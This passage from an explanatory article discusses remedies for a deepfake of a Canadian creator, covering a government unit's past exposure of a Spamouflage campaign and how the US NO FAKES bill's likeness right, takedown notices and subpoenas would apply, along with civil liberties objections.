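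It has responded to the misuse of a private person's likeness before. In October 2023 it exposed a Spamouflage campaign that flooded Canadian politicians' social media pages with comments claiming that a Canada-based critic of the Chinese Communist Party had accused them of crimes and ethical violations. The campaign also used probable deepfakes of the critic. As in Claire's case, the operators targeted the person whose face appeared and also used that person's voice to damage others.

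A public statement of this kind could help Claire more than a correction on her own account. Reporters would probably cover it, sponsors would have an official document to rely on, and platforms would have a reason to remove the accounts as a group. The unit would need evidence that the campaign was foreign and important enough to expose. The McGill report provides some of that evidence, but the unit isn't known to have published a finding on this network. Creators who want the unit to look at their cases could send their records to Global Affairs and to the McGill researchers, who can compare them with the accounts already identified.

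### A law that protects likeness directly

The American NO FAKES bill would give people a right over realistic digital copies of their face and voice. Members of Congress reintroduced it in April 2025, and whether it has advanced since then is unconfirmed. (Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025 through its copyright law. Whether that is in force is also unconfirmed.)

The 2025 text's definition of a digital replica includes real footage whose fundamental character someone has materially changed. The fake of Claire should qualify, because the operator turned her own video into an announcement she never made. She wouldn't have to own the copyright in the original, so the right would also help a commentator copied from a television interview. She also wouldn't have to be a candidate or prove that her reputation had suffered.

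The bill would let her send a platform a notice much like a copyright notice. The platform would have to remove the video and use a digital fingerprint to find and remove other copies. That would deal with simple re-uploads, but a new script over the same clip might produce a fingerprint that doesn't match. She could also ask an American court clerk for a subpoena to identify the uploader, which would be quicker than applying to a Canadian judge for a Norwich order. Either way, she would get only the details the uploader had given the platform.

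The bill would class the new right as intellectual property, and Section 230 doesn't protect American platforms from intellectual property claims. A platform that ignored a valid notice could therefore have to pay damages. The text doesn't restrict the right to Americans, but a Canadian creator would probably need to show that the copying or the platform's conduct was connected to the United States.

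The bill makes exceptions for news, criticism, satire and parody. Civil liberties groups have objected that platforms would remove lawful videos to avoid liability, and that people could use the subpoenas to unmask anonymous critics. The subpoena is the more serious problem, because a clerk can issue one without a judge weighing the speaker's privacy, whereas Canadian courts consider privacy before they grant a Norwich order. A Canadian version could keep the takedown notice and let a judge decide whether to identify the uploader.
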